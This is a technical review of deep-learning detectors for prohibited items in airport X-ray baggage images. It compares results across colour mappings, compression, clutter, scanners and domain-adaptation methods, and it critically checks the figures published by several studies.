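The best score rose from 0.693 with colour to 0.700 with colour and raw images, but different networks achieved these scores. CARAFE gained 0.022 and YOLACT 0.018, while the other two gained 0.004 or less. Each setting has only one score, so gains that small could be due to chance.

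The single-energy rows are more informative, because one reading alone carries little information about material. Every network still scored within 0.025 of its colour result on either reading, so shape and shading were nearly enough to recognise these six classes.

The effective atomic number, which indicates material but largely leaves out thickness, produced the lowest scores. Toasters scored about the same as in colour, but hairdryer scores fell from 0.596–0.659 to 0.395–0.521. Bhowmik and colleagues suggest that objects looked too similar to the background. That would fit these results, since a mostly plastic hairdryer and the clothes around it are both organic, whereas a toaster contains a lot of metal.

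Colour also beat the three raw images together, by 0.005 to 0.023. The scanner calculates the colours from the raw readings, so the colour images can't contain more information unless the scanner's export reduced the precision of the raw readings. The form of the input seems to matter, and networks pre-trained on photographs, like these four, may adapt better to coloured pictures. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes a similar effect in cargo scans, where taking the logarithm of the image improved performance substantially without adding information. *CRaFT-XDet* also reports a higher score after rearranging the colour channels, 0.939 instead of 0.920, though its description of the training is inconsistent.

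A second Durham experiment, *Joint Sub-component Level Segmentation and Classification for Anomaly Detection* (Bhowmik and Breckon, 2022), found no consistent advantage for colour or raw readings. Its networks classified each part of an electrical item as normal or anomalous. The dataset is the same size as the first experiment's and comes from the same scanner model, so it is probably the same collection. With ResNet-50, accuracy was 0.97 on both colour and the combined raw readings, but the false-positive rate was 4.5% on colour and 6.1% on the raw readings. With the other two networks, the false-positive rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the raw readings.

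Material information should matter more for substances that have no fixed shape. *Multi-contrast x-ray identification of inhomogeneous materials and their discrimination through deep learning* (2023) includes a test of this kind with explosives, using a scanner that also recorded dark-field images, which respond to fine structure inside a material. When the researchers removed these images and applied the same network, recall fell by 10 percentage points and the network missed 32 more explosives. Ordinary baggage scanners don't record dark-field images, so the result is not direct evidence about colour, but it suggests that results for toasters and laptops may not hold for explosives.

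### Laptops on other makers' scanners

Bhowmik and colleagues then tested the detectors on coloured images of laptops from two other manufacturers' scanners, 488 from a Smiths scanner and 107 from a Rapiscan one. The table gives AP for laptops and, for comparison, the colour-trained detector's score on images from the scanner it was trained on.

| Network | Gilardoni, colour training | Smiths, colour training | Smiths, colour and raw training | Rapiscan, colour training | Rapiscan, colour and raw training |
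|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.807 | 0.530 | 0.593 |
| YOLACT | 0.770 | 0.633 | 0.782 | 0.344 | 0.521 |
| CARAFE | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.476 | 0.611 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.518 | 0.587 |

Adding raw images to the training set raised all eight scores. CARAFE improved from 0.775 to 0.835 on the Smiths images and from 0.476 to 0.611 on the Rapiscan images. The paper's text compares 0.835 with 0.763, but its table gives 0.763 as the score for Cascade Mask R-CNN, so CARAFE's gain on the Smiths images is 0.060, not 0.072.

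The Rapiscan figures are less certain because they come from only 107 images. A percentage near 50% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 5 points, and AP is probably no more precise. The agreement between the four networks adds only a little certainty, because they share the same test images. The figures also cover only laptops, which are large and have a regular outline, so results for knives might differ.

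The gain is much larger here than on the Gilardoni scanner. The detectors may have learned about materials from the raw readings, or the readings may only have made the training images more varied.

The test images suggest that the improvement came from more varied training images, as Bhowmik and colleagues also suggest. The test images contain only colour, so at test time the detector has no more information about a laptop's materials than one trained on colour alone. Since it accepts an ordinary coloured image, the raw readings were presumably added to training as extra pictures of the same bags, not as extra channels. The detector then saw each laptop in several renderings with the same label and outline, but only some had the Gilardoni colours, which would make those colours less useful to learn.

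Material information could still have helped indirectly, for example if training on the raw images helped the network detect battery cells in the coloured ones. Bhowmik and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training another detector on the coloured images plus recoloured or grey copies, for the same number of steps. If that detector had improved as much, variety would be enough to explain the gain. They don't report such a test, and the larger training set may also have meant more training steps.

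The answer has practical value, because anyone can recolour an image, while raw readings require the manufacturer's cooperation.

### JPEG compression

An airport that sends its images to screeners in another building may need to compress them. JPEG does this by discarding fine detail, and it usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness. In *Operationalizing Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Prohibited Object Detection in X-Ray Imagery*, Webb, Bhowmik and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on two detectors, Cascade R-CNN and FreeAnchor (a one-stage detector that learns which anchors to match with each object). They compressed OPIXray and SIXray images at JPEG qualities of 95, 50 and 10, where a lower number means a smaller file and a worse picture. The scores in the table are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the scores after the detector was retrained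 on images compressed at quality 10.

| Dataset and detector | As published | Quality 95 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 | Quality 10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray, Cascade R-CNN | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.782 | 0.849 |
| OPIXray, FreeAnchor | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.774 | 0.874 |
| SIXray, Cascade R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.746 | 0.738 |
| SIXray, FreeAnchor | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.845 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

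Compressing images to quality 50 lowered detection scores by at most 0.005 on OPIXray and 0.017 on SIXray. Quality 10 lowered them by between 0.077 and 0.103. Retraining recovered nearly all of that loss on OPIXray but none of it on SIXray. Webb and colleagues think this is because SIXray images already have a lower resolution, so heavy compression leaves too little to learn from.

Small differences in these scores mean little. When Webb and colleagues retrained Cascade R-CNN on OPIXray, it scored 0.852 at quality 95 and 0.861 at quality 50, although the images at quality 95 keep more detail. Scores evidently vary by about 0.01 between training runs for reasons other than image quality. However, they warn that even a fall of 1–2% may be unacceptable in security screening.

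The published OPIXray images are also a poor starting point because Wei, Tao and colleagues (2020), who introduced the dataset in *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection*, stored them as JPEG files. The experiment therefore measures a second round of compression, and the effect of the first is unknown. PIDray would be more suitable because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), who describe it in *PIDray*, saved its images in PNG, a lossless format.

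The compression results are consistent with the idea that detectors do not need exact colours, but they do not prove it, because strong compression blurs edges as well as colours and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Webb and colleagues also altered the training images and tested on unaltered ones, which helps in judging whether variety explains the laptop results. On OPIXray, random cropping raised mAP by about 0.03 for both detectors, more than raw readings added for any Durham network on its own scanner. On SIXray, it lowered mAP slightly. Equalising the brightness levels changed scores by between −0.012 and +0.003 across the two datasets. So varied training images do not always help on familiar data. Each test used a single dataset, though, and variety may help more when the scanner changes.

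### Overlap and clutter

Overlap changes an object's colour, but its edges usually stay visible. A detector that relied mainly on colour should therefore perform worst where items overlap.

OPIXray can be used to test this because its 1,776 test images are grouped by overlap, with 922 showing little or none, 548 partial overlap, and 306 severe or full overlap. SSD, an early one-stage detector, had an mAP of 0.755, 0.695 and 0.663 on the three groups. The drop isn't explained by the larger share of straight knives, SSD's weakest class, in the last group (21% of items, compared with about 10% in the first), because mAP gives every class equal weight. The mAP of the newer YOLOv8 fell much less.

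Wei and colleagues created the overlap with software, inserting the blades into scans of real bags. Real overlap may be harder, or at least different.

Wei and colleagues also built a module, DOAM, that gives SSD extra information about edges and materials. It raised mAP by 0.024 on images with little overlap and by 0.045 on images with severe overlap. Across all test images, mAP rose from 0.709 to 0.728 with the edge part alone and to 0.740 with both parts, so the edge part provided more than half of the gain. The "material" part averages features over small regions of the coloured image, so it may respond to texture as well as material. DOAM later made YOLOv8 worse, so these results are evidence only about what SSD lacked.

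PIDray is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues placed prohibited items at random in real passengers' bags and scanned the bags on machines from three manufacturers. Their "easy" test images contain one prohibited item and their "hard" ones contain several, so the labels don't indicate how much objects overlap. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, a stricter measure than the one used for OPIXray.

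| Detector | One item | Several items | Deliberately hidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.579 | 0.474 | 0.285 |
| RetinaNet | 0.658 | 0.551 | 0.432 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.658 | 0.569 | 0.442 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.662 | 0.586 | 0.438 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 0.719 | 0.632 | 0.468 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN with additions by Zhang and colleagues | 0.745 | 0.648 | 0.530 |

Every detector's score fell by more than 0.2 between bags with one item and bags with a hidden item. YOLOv8's score fell roughly half as much at the looser IoU threshold of 0.5. The larger drop in the table probably comes partly from less exact boxes and partly from older networks.

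The additions by Zhang and colleagues helped most with hidden items. One addition checks whether an image contains any prohibited item before the network tries to locate it. They included this check because standard training software drops images without bounding boxes, and detectors trained that way made many errors on harmless bags. They also changed how the network combines coarse and fine features, so the check may not account for the whole gain.

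PIDray contains only 2 to 15 different specimens of each kind of item. Unless Zhang and colleagues kept some of these specimens out of training, detectors could perform worse on unfamiliar items in clutter than these scores suggest.

### Detecting from outlines

A more direct test of the value of shape is to remove most other information. In *Trainable Structure Tensors for Autonomous Baggage Threat Detection Under Extreme Occlusion*, Hassan, Akçay and colleagues (2020) first turn the image into a map of its edges. They measure how quickly brightness changes in four directions, multiply the results in pairs, and add the two strongest of the ten distinct products. A network then keeps the outlines of prohibited items and suppresses the rest.

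This detector had an mAP of 0.967 on GDXray, a collection of grey images, and 0.753 on OPIXray. The GDXray score is less impressive because the backgrounds are very simple, so the OPIXray score is more useful. It is above the 0.709 that Wei and colleagues got from SSD with full-colour images, but below their 0.820 for FCOS and 0.877 for FreeAnchor. A detector can therefore work reasonably well in cluttered bags by using outlines. The stronger detectors' advantage could come from texture or a better network rather than colour.

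An earlier version, in *Cascaded Structure Tensor Framework for Robust Identification of Heavily Occluded Baggage Items* (Hassan, Akçay and colleagues, 2020), scored 0.934 on GDXray and 0.960 on the coloured SIXray images. This version uses outlines only to locate objects, then classifies a crop of the picture, so its scores are weaker evidence about shape.

Outlines do not remove the scanner problem either. When Hassan and colleagues pooled four datasets from different scanners, their chosen network's IoU between predicted and true items fell to 0.531, compared with at least 0.589 on each dataset alone. The pooled set also has more classes to tell apart, which may account for part of the fall.

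### How much risk comes from the colour table

Colour mapping discards information, but less than a grey display would. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* cites the argument that most cargo scanners record 16 bits per pixel, or 65,536 levels, while an ordinary grey display shows 8 bits, or 256 levels. A colour image has 24 bits per pixel, 8 in each of three channels. Two 16-bit energy readings need 32, and the colour table uses only some of the available colours. The Durham results give little sign that this loss matters for objects with a familiar shape. It is more likely to matter for explosives and other substances that a detector must identify by material.

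The larger risk is that a detector learns one manufacturer's colours, though this seems to depend on the network. On the Smiths images, colour-trained YOLACT scored 0.137 lower than on images from the scanner it was trained on, while CARAFE and Mask R-CNN scored no lower. All four networks did badly on the Rapiscan images, but that scanner may also have a different beam angle and resolution, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the colour table.

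Colour also doesn't reliably help detectors find items whose shape is hard to see. The outline detector had its lowest OPIXray AP, 0.561, on straight knives, but SSD scored only 0.350 on them with full colour.

A manufacturer could measure the effect of the colour table directly by passing the same raw readings through two tables and scoring one detector on both sets of pictures. The bags, beam angles and resolution would be identical, so any difference in score would come from colour. None of these studies includes that test.

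## Tests across scanners and datasets

To test whether an airport could keep its detector after replacing its scanners, researchers train a detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another. Their results range from an mAP of 0.91 to an accuracy of 1.3%. The two sets of images usually differ in other ways too, so interpreting the scores requires knowing how each test was set up.

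### Smiths and Nuctech images

Gaus and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They trained Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet on one collection of X-ray images, tested them on another, and then swapped the two. The first collection, Dbf3, contains images of staged cabin bags from a Smiths Detection scanner, with 3,192 images of firearms, 1,204 of firearm parts and 3,207 of knives. The second is a subset of SIXray with 3,130 images of firearms and 1,953 of knives, from a Nuctech scanner in a metro system.

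This table compares, for each test scanner, a detector trained on that scanner's images with one trained on the other scanner's images. This is a fairer way to measure the effect of changing scanners than testing one detector on both scanners' images, because one set of bags may be easier for any detector. The last column gives the change in the mean of the two APs. The table omits firearm parts because SIXray has no such class.

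| Test images | Detector | Firearms, same scanner | Firearms, other scanner | Knives, same scanner | Knives, other scanner | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths | Faster R-CNN | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.88 | +0.030 |
| Smiths | Mask R-CNN | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.055 |
| Smiths | RetinaNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.66 | −0.045 |
| Nuctech | Faster R-CNN | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.015 |
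| Nuctech | Mask R-CNN | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.030 |
| Nuctech | RetinaNet | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.025 |

Five of the six detectors scored 0.015 to 0.055 lower than a detector trained on the test scanner, and the sixth scored higher. The average drop was 0.023, which is very small given that the manufacturer, colour table and type of site all changed at once.

RetinaNet had the lowest cross-scanner mAP, 0.76 on the Smiths images, with an AP of 0.66 for knives. The change of scanner explains only part of the low knife score, since RetinaNet trained on Smiths images reached 0.73 for knives. Gaus and colleagues attribute the weak knife scores to differences in the bags' contents. Knives in the SIXray images mostly lie on or under electronic items, while those in Dbf3 have very different shapes and more varied surroundings. These differences would lower a detector's scores even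 if the same scanner had produced both datasets.

Oddly, the Faster R-CNN trained on Nuctech images was better at finding items in Smiths images than the one trained on Smiths images, although it had seen fewer knives. The paper concludes that training on SIXray gives better detectors in general, even on Dbf3, but its tables support this only for Faster R-CNN. It reports one score for each setting and doesn't state which images served as the test set, so a difference of 0.03 in either direction could easily be chance.

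The paper's abstract gives a cross-scanner mAP of 0.87, which is not in the results table. The table and conclusion both give 0.85 and 0.91 for Faster R-CNN. The same paper's look-alike test, which used a third manufacturer's scanner, had less encouraging results even for real items. Faster R-CNN trained on Smiths images flagged 81% of the images that contained a real item.

### Three machines in one benchmark

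Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection*, built the EDS dataset to study directly how detectors transfer between scanners. They use "endogenous shift" to mean differences between sets of images caused by the imaging mechanism and the hardware. They contrast it with changes in the surroundings, which people can usually see, such as fog in a street photograph.

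The EDS images come from three machines and show 31,654 labelled items in bags that the researchers packed. The ten classes are mostly household goods: plastic bottles, glass bottles, pressurised containers, lighters, knives, scissors, power banks, umbrellas, laptops and other devices. The researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six training and test pairs.

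*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* reports all six for each of its ten detectors. The table shows five of them, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "1→2" means training on machine 1 and testing on machine 2.

| Detector | 1→2 | 1→3 | 2→1 | 2→3 | 3→1 | 3→2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.482 | 0.555 | 0.454 | 0.619 | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.547 |
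| DINO with Swin-B | 0.404 | 0.612 | 0.452 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.645 | 0.560 |
| RT-DETR with HGNetV2 | 0.506 | 0.569 | 0.506 | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 0.573 |
| YOLOv8 with Next-ViT-S | 0.512 | 0.603 | 0.515 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Co-DETR with Swin-B | 0.557 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.653 |

These scores are far below those of Gaus and colleagues, but we can't tell how much the change of machine lowered them, because the comparison has no EDS score for a detector trained and tested on the same machine. YOLOv8 averaged 0.849 on the other five datasets, 0.30 more than on EDS. Some of that gap must come from the items and bags in EDS, but how much is unknown.

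All ten detectors, including the five not shown, have their two lowest scores on 1→2 and 2→1. Machines 1 and 2 also differ most in how large the items appear. The 2025 comparison counts an item as large if it covers more than 96 × 96 pixels. By that measure, 73% of the items from machine 1 are large, compared with 54% from machine 3 and only 29% from machine 2. A detector trained on machine 1 has therefore learned mostly from large items and is tested on much smaller ones from machine 2.

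Item size may explain a good part of the loss. The pattern does not prove this, because machines 1 and 2 could also differ most in colour or sharpness. A researcher could easily test the explanation by rescaling the images from machine 2 until the items match the size of those from machine 1, then scoring the same detector again. If size is the main cause, an airport could recover much of the loss by resizing images, without retraining the detector.

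Co-DETR had the highest score on every pair. The paper credits transformers in general, claiming that attention learns more abstract features of an object. The other results don't fit this explanation well. DINO uses the same Swin-B network, and Co-DETR's detection stage is based on DINO's, yet DINO's mean was only 0.013 above YOLOv8's, and it scored well below YOLOv8 on 1→2. RT-DETR with the partly transformer-based Next-ViT-S averaged only 0.504. Co-DETR differs from DINO mainly in its training, which uses several extra prediction stages that are removed from the finished detector. Those stages are a more likely reason for its lead than attention.

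The three modules designed for X-ray images again made YOLOv8 worse, with means of 0.416 to 0.446. Two of them are supposed to emphasise edges and boundaries, which should survive a change of colour table, so this result counts against the idea that shape-based additions help a detector work on a different scanner.

### Adapting a detector to a new scanner

An airport with a new scanner can collect thousands of images from it within days, but labelling them takes much longer. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the detector trains on labelled images from the old scanner, called the source, and unlabelled images from the new one, called the target.

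The older one is feature alignment, which tries to remove traces of the scanner from the detector's features. In its most common form, the researchers add a small second network that receives the features of an image and guesses which scanner produced it. This scanner classifier trains to guess correctly. At the same time, the layers that produce the features train to find items and to make the classifier fail, by minimising

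L = L_det − λ L_scan

where L_det is the usual detection loss on the labelled images, L_scan is the classifier's loss, and λ sets how much the second aim counts. If the classifier gives the right scanner a probability of 99%, its loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.01. If it can do no better than guess between two equally common scanners, its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The feature layers therefore gain by moving it from the first state towards the second. When they succeed, a knife should produce similar features on both machines, and the later layers, which have only seen labels from the old scanner, can recognise it on the new one.

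This global alignment can fail when the bags differ as well as the scanners. Suppose 20% of the bags on the old scanner contain a laptop and 60% on the new one do. The classifier can then use the presence of a laptop to predict which scanner produced an image, and the feature layers can make that prediction harder by suppressing the features that distinguish laptops from other objects. Tao and colleagues reduce this risk with PSN, which combines global alignment with a local step that matches prototypes, the typical features of each class, across scanners.

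Training the two networks against each other is also hard to keep stable, according to *Cross Domain Object Detection by Target-Perceived Dual Branch Distillation* (2022), which deals with photographs. The paper adds that alignment limits how well a detector can tell objects apart. In its example of a foggy street, a detector with adversarial alignment reported a motorcycle and a person in the wrong places.

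The second approach, self-distillation, uses the detector's own predictions on the new images as training targets. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-RAY*, applied a version called ALDI++ to EDS. It works as follows:

1. The detector first trains on labelled images from the old scanner only, with strong random alterations to the images. These make it less dependent on the exact look of that scanner.
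2. The training program makes two copies, a teacher and a student.
3. In each round, the student receives equal numbers of images from both scanners. On the labelled ones it trains in the ordinary way.
4. For each unlabelled image, the teacher receives a lightly altered version and the student a heavily altered one. The student's weights then change so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.
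5. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, for example 0.1% of the way, and the next round begins.

The student model has to match the teacher model's output using a worse image, so it must learn which features of the new scanner's images are reliable. The teacher averages over many training rounds, so a single bad round has little effect on it.

Earlier methods kept only the teacher's confident predictions and treated them as labels. If the teacher gives a box 60% for knife, 30% for scissors and 10% for background, a threshold of 80% discards it. ALDI++ instead trains the student on all three percentages. It does this in both stages of Faster R-CNN, for both box scores and box positions.

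The abstract of *ALDI-RAY* lists feature alignment as part of the method, but according to the method section, ALDI++ turns alignment off to make training more stable, with little effect on accuracy. The results are therefore evidence for self-distillation and strong image alterations.

| Method | 1→2 | 1→3 | 2→1 | 2→3 | 3→1 | 3→2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, VGG-16 | 0.309 | 0.420 | 0.352 | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.411 | 0.402 |
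| PSN | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.514 | 0.578 | 0.586 | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| ALDI++, VGG-16 | 0.477 | 0.597 | 0.527 | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.526 | 0.564 |
| ALDI++, FPN | 0.596 | 0.735 | 0.644 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.661 | 0.681 |
| ALDI++, ViTDet | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.773 | 0.719 | 0.725 |

With the same VGG-16 network, ALDI++ raised the mean from 0.402 without adaptation to 0.564. This was only 0.016 higher than PSN's mean, and ALDI++ scored lower than PSN on both pairs with machine 2 as the target.

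The true gain may be smaller. Heidari and colleagues also report AP for each class, and the average over the ten classes rises from 0.496 without adaptation to 0.620 with ALDI++, a gain of 0.124. The averages over classes and over pairs should match. They agree to within 0.002 for the five earlier methods, but differ by 0.094 for the unadapted detector and 0.056 for ALDI++. The two unadapted scores may come from different training runs, which could explain the first mismatch. If the correct scores are 0.496 without adaptation and 0.564 with ALDI++, adaptation added only 0.068. Adaptation probably does help, since every method beat both unadapted scores, but the size of the benefit is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

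Replacing VGG-16 with ViTDet, a transformer network, raised the score by another 0.161, about as much as adaptation had. There are no unadapted scores for FPN or ViTDet, so we can't tell how much adaptation contributed to their results. Co-DETR reached 0.653 in the 2025 comparison without using any images from the target machine. For an airport with an old detector, a better network may help more than adaptation, though it could use both.

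EDS is also a favourable test of these methods. *STING-BEE* lists no harmless bags in the dataset, so every unlabelled image contains at least one item for the teacher to recognise, and on average more than two. In a real lane, nearly all bags are harmless. At SIXray's rate of one image in 119, 10,000 images from an airport's new scanner would include about 84 with a prohibited item, spread over several classes. The student could learn a lot about how ordinary luggage looks on the new machine, which might reduce false alarms, but it would see few knives, and if the teacher missed those, the student would learn to miss them too.

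### From STCray to SIXray and PIDray

The lowest scores come from *STING-BEE*, a paper that introduces the STCray dataset and a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. Its researchers trained the model and four ordinary detectors on STCray, then tested all five on combined SIXray and PIDray images, counting only the classes the datasets share. They report accuracy at two IoU thresholds instead of AP.

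| Model | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 | Accuracy at IoU 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| PSN | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| SDANet | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| STING-BEE | 8.7% | 21.5% |

DETR is an early transformer detector, and SDANet is a detector published with the PIDray dataset. PSN, which was designed to handle changes of scanner, did about twice as well as Faster R-CNN but still failed on nearly everything.

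Every score at least nearly doubles when the IoU threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so part of the problem is where the model places its boxes. The lower threshold is very lenient, since a box of the right size passes even when it is shifted sideways by 60% of its width. According to *STING-BEE*, the model's boxes often cover only part of a heavily hidden item, such as the tip of a knife or the head of a hammer. A screener who saw a box around the tip would still open the bag, so accuracy at 0.5 understates the model's usefulness at a checkpoint.

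The model also had help that the detectors did not. Its scores of 8.7% and 21.5% match its overall scores elsewhere in the paper, which pool three kinds of task. In one, the user names the item, for instance by asking where the gun is, and the model only has to place the box. Faster R-CNN has to detect the gun without being told there is one. In the tasks where the model described the bag unaided, it located 12.5% of items in bags with one item and 4.8% in bags with several, at the stricter threshold. The hint therefore can't explain the model's whole lead, but it does make the table's comparison with the detectors unfair.

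In a separate test, models had to name the classes in an image but not draw boxes around them. The test used 13,412 images from SIXray, 47,000 from PIDray and 1,900 from COMPASS-XP, which was collected with yet another scanner. STING-BEE scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.347, and the best of the five general vision-language models scored 0.185. Poorly placed boxes are therefore not the only problem, since STING-BEE often failed to identify what was in the bag.

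Faster R-CNN's 1.5% is far below the 0.85 and 0.91 that the same type of detector achieved between Smiths and Nuctech images, but this reflects training on STCray more than changing scanners. Michael and colleagues measured an AP of only 0.127 for Faster R-CNN on STCray's own test images. STCray contains systematically hidden items, including 3D-printed guns with faint outlines and explosives in separate parts, and a detector that has learned little from such images has little to apply to other datasets.

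### Clusters of backgrounds as "scanners"

The last approach aims to train a detector that works on any new scanner without needing images from it. *CRaFT-XDet* claims to do this by training across several "scanner environments". For a detector trained only on SIXray, it reports an mAP of 0.885 on OPIXray and 0.817 on HiXray at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The environments are groups of images with similar backgrounds. SIXray has no labels for individual machines, so the paper treats each group as if it came from a different scanner. To form the groups, the method covers up the predicted items, extracts features from the rest of each image, and clusters the images with k-means. The best-known setting uses five groups.

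Training then adds a penalty for features that work better in one group than in another. To compute it, the detector's output is multiplied by a number w, set to 1. The slope for each group is how quickly its loss would change if w changed slightly, and the penalty is the average of the squared slopes. If the detector is too confident on sparse bags and not confident enough on crowded ones, the two slopes have opposite signs and may cancel in an ordinary average, so normal training may leave both errors uncorrected. Squaring the slopes prevents them from cancelling, so the penalty pushes the detector towards features that are equally reliable in both groups.

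This is a sensible way to make a detector less dependent on what surrounds an item, but it is much weaker as preparation for a new scanner. Gaus and colleagues say the SIXray images came from a Nuctech scanner, and if they all came from one model, no clustering could divide them by scanner. The groups would more likely separate crowded bags from sparse ones, or clothes from electronics. *CRaFT-XDet* acknowledges that its clusters only approximate scanner environments, but it does not check how good the approximation is.

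The paper supports its method with a theorem whose assumptions have the same gap. The proof assumes that environments differ only in their backgrounds and that the relation between an item's appearance and its class stays the same. A new scanner breaks this assumption because its colour table, resolution and beam angle change the image of a knife as well as the clothes around it. The resulting bound limits the loss on a new dataset by the distance between the two sets of backgrounds, with no term for changes to the item. Even when only the backgrounds differ, the proof needs an unlimited number of environments and an unlimited penalty.

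The experiments that isolate the penalty all use SIXray. Adding only the penalty to YOLOv8 raised mAP from 0.877 to 0.920, and removing it from the full system lowered mAP from 0.939 to 0.928. Increasing the number of groups from three to ten raised mAP from 0.930 to 0.939, with nearly all of the gain by five. These results suggest that balancing the detector across backgrounds helps on familiar images, but they are not evidence that it helps on unfamiliar machines. The paper does not report OPIXray or HiXray scores for plain YOLOv8 trained on SIXray, which are needed to tell whether the method improves transfer.

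The cross-dataset scores are hard to accept. SIXray and HiXray have no class in common. A detector trained on guns, knives, wrenches, pliers, scissors and hammers has no output for water, laptops or cosmetics, so it could not reach a mean AP of 0.817 over HiXray's classes. OPIXray contains scissors, but it divides knives into four types that SIXray treats as one, and the paper gives no rule for matching them. The paper also lists SIXray results for handcuffs and lighters, which are in PIDray but not in SIXray. Either the training data included more than SIXray, or the scoring involved a step that the paper leaves out.

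The scores raise the same doubt. On OPIXray, the mAP drops from 0.885 at an IoU of 0.5 to 0.420 when averaged over the stricter thresholds, which *CRaFT-XDet* attributes to geometric distortion between scanners. But YOLOv8 had a similar drop, from 0.868 to 0.413, in the 2025 comparison, where it had trained on OPIXray. A detector that was really being tested on a new scanner and a new set of labels would be unlikely to match one trained on the target dataset so closely.

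A researcher could test the claim about scanners properly on EDS, which records the machine that produced each image. The detector would be trained on two machines and tested on the third, with the penalty using the true machines as groups in one run, background clusters in another, and random groups in a third. If the clusters did no better than random groups, the claim would fail. If they did almost as well as the true machines, the method would be useful for the many datasets that don't record the scanner.

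### Why the results disagree

The next table shows what changed between training and test images in the three sets of results we can compare. It also gives the cross-scanner scores before any adaptation.

| Test | Other changes besides the scanner | Classes | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaus and colleagues | Staged cabin bags against metro luggage | Firearms, knives | mAP, IoU threshold not stated | 0.76–0.91 |
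| EDS, in the 2025 comparison | Item size in pixels, mix of items | Ten, mostly household goods | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 0.42–0.65 (means) |
| *STING-BEE* | Bags, degree of concealment, types of gun and knife | Those shared by the datasets | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 | 1.3–8.7% |

Results depend heavily on which classes are scored. On EDS, Faster R-CNN without adaptation had an AP of 0.874 for laptops and 0.852 for umbrellas, but 0.265 for scissors and 0.165 for knives. Scoring only laptops, as the Durham energy study did in its scanner test, would give a result about five times as high as scoring only knives, with the same detector and the same machines. The laptop figure is close to irrelevant for a checkpoint, and an average over the ten classes hides how much lower the AP is for knives and scissors.

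Gaus and colleagues also scored knives and got 0.66 to 0.88, so the difference in classes does not fully explain the gap. Their networks were stronger, with a 101-layer ResNet instead of VGG-16. Their training sets contained 1,953 and 3,207 images with knives, while each EDS machine supplied about 10,000 items across ten classes. Knives also had the lowest scores on EDS across the ten detectors in the 2025 comparison, most of which are newer than those Gaus and colleagues used, so the knives in EDS may be hard to detect on any machine. Scores from training and testing on the same EDS machine would show whether they are.

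IoU thresholds explain some of the remaining differences. Averaging over thresholds up to 0.95 lowers YOLOv8's mean on EDS from 0.547 to 0.386. Gaus and colleagues give the threshold for their hit and false-alarm counts but not for AP. It was probably 0.5, since their AP values reach 0.94 for firearms. If so, their scores and those from EDS are on the same scale, and the threshold doesn't explain the gap between them.

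The contents of the bags also change along with the scanner in every one of these tests, which can make the loss from changing scanners look smaller or larger than it is. Faster R-CNN improved when it moved to the Smiths images, perhaps because crowded metro luggage was better training for staged cabin bags than the staged bags were for each other. If so, the improvement would hide a real loss from the change of machine. In the STCray test, a change in how people hid the items probably made the loss look worse. Even in EDS, the bags vary. Heidari and colleagues note that its three parts date from different periods, and machine 1 contributed 11,652 items while the others contributed about 10,000 each.

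Researchers could separate the two effects by scanning each bag on both machines, one right after the other. They would train one detector on each machine's images of some of the bags, then test both detectors on each machine's images of the rest. Because the test bags would be identical, the difference between the two detectors' results on the same machine's images would measure how much worse a detector performs when it is trained on the other machine. The only extra work would be a second scan of each bag and a second set of bounding boxes.

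## Tests with harmless look-alike objects

A change of scanner also complicates the main test of how detectors respond to look-alike objects. For the Durham Adversarial Dataset, Gaus and colleagues scanned ordinary luggage on a Gilardoni machine and collected 200 images with harmless L-shaped metal brackets and 200 with real prohibited items. They used the set only for testing. The detectors were trained on the Smiths or the Nuctech images, so none had been trained on images from the Gilardoni scanner.

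The test scores each image as a yes or no. Correctly detecting any weapon class in an image with a real item counts as a hit, and detecting any weapon class in a bracket image counts as a false alarm. The paper reports only percentages, but the counts in this table follow from its detection rates, precision and accuracy. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are versions of the underlying network with 50 and 101 layers.

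| Training images | Detector | Images with a real item flagged | Bracket images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 171 of 200 (85.5%) | 44 of 210 (21.0%) |
| Smiths | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 162 of 200 (81.0%) | 23 of 200 (11.5%) |
| Smiths | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 147 of 200 (73.5%) | 36 of 200 (18.0%) |
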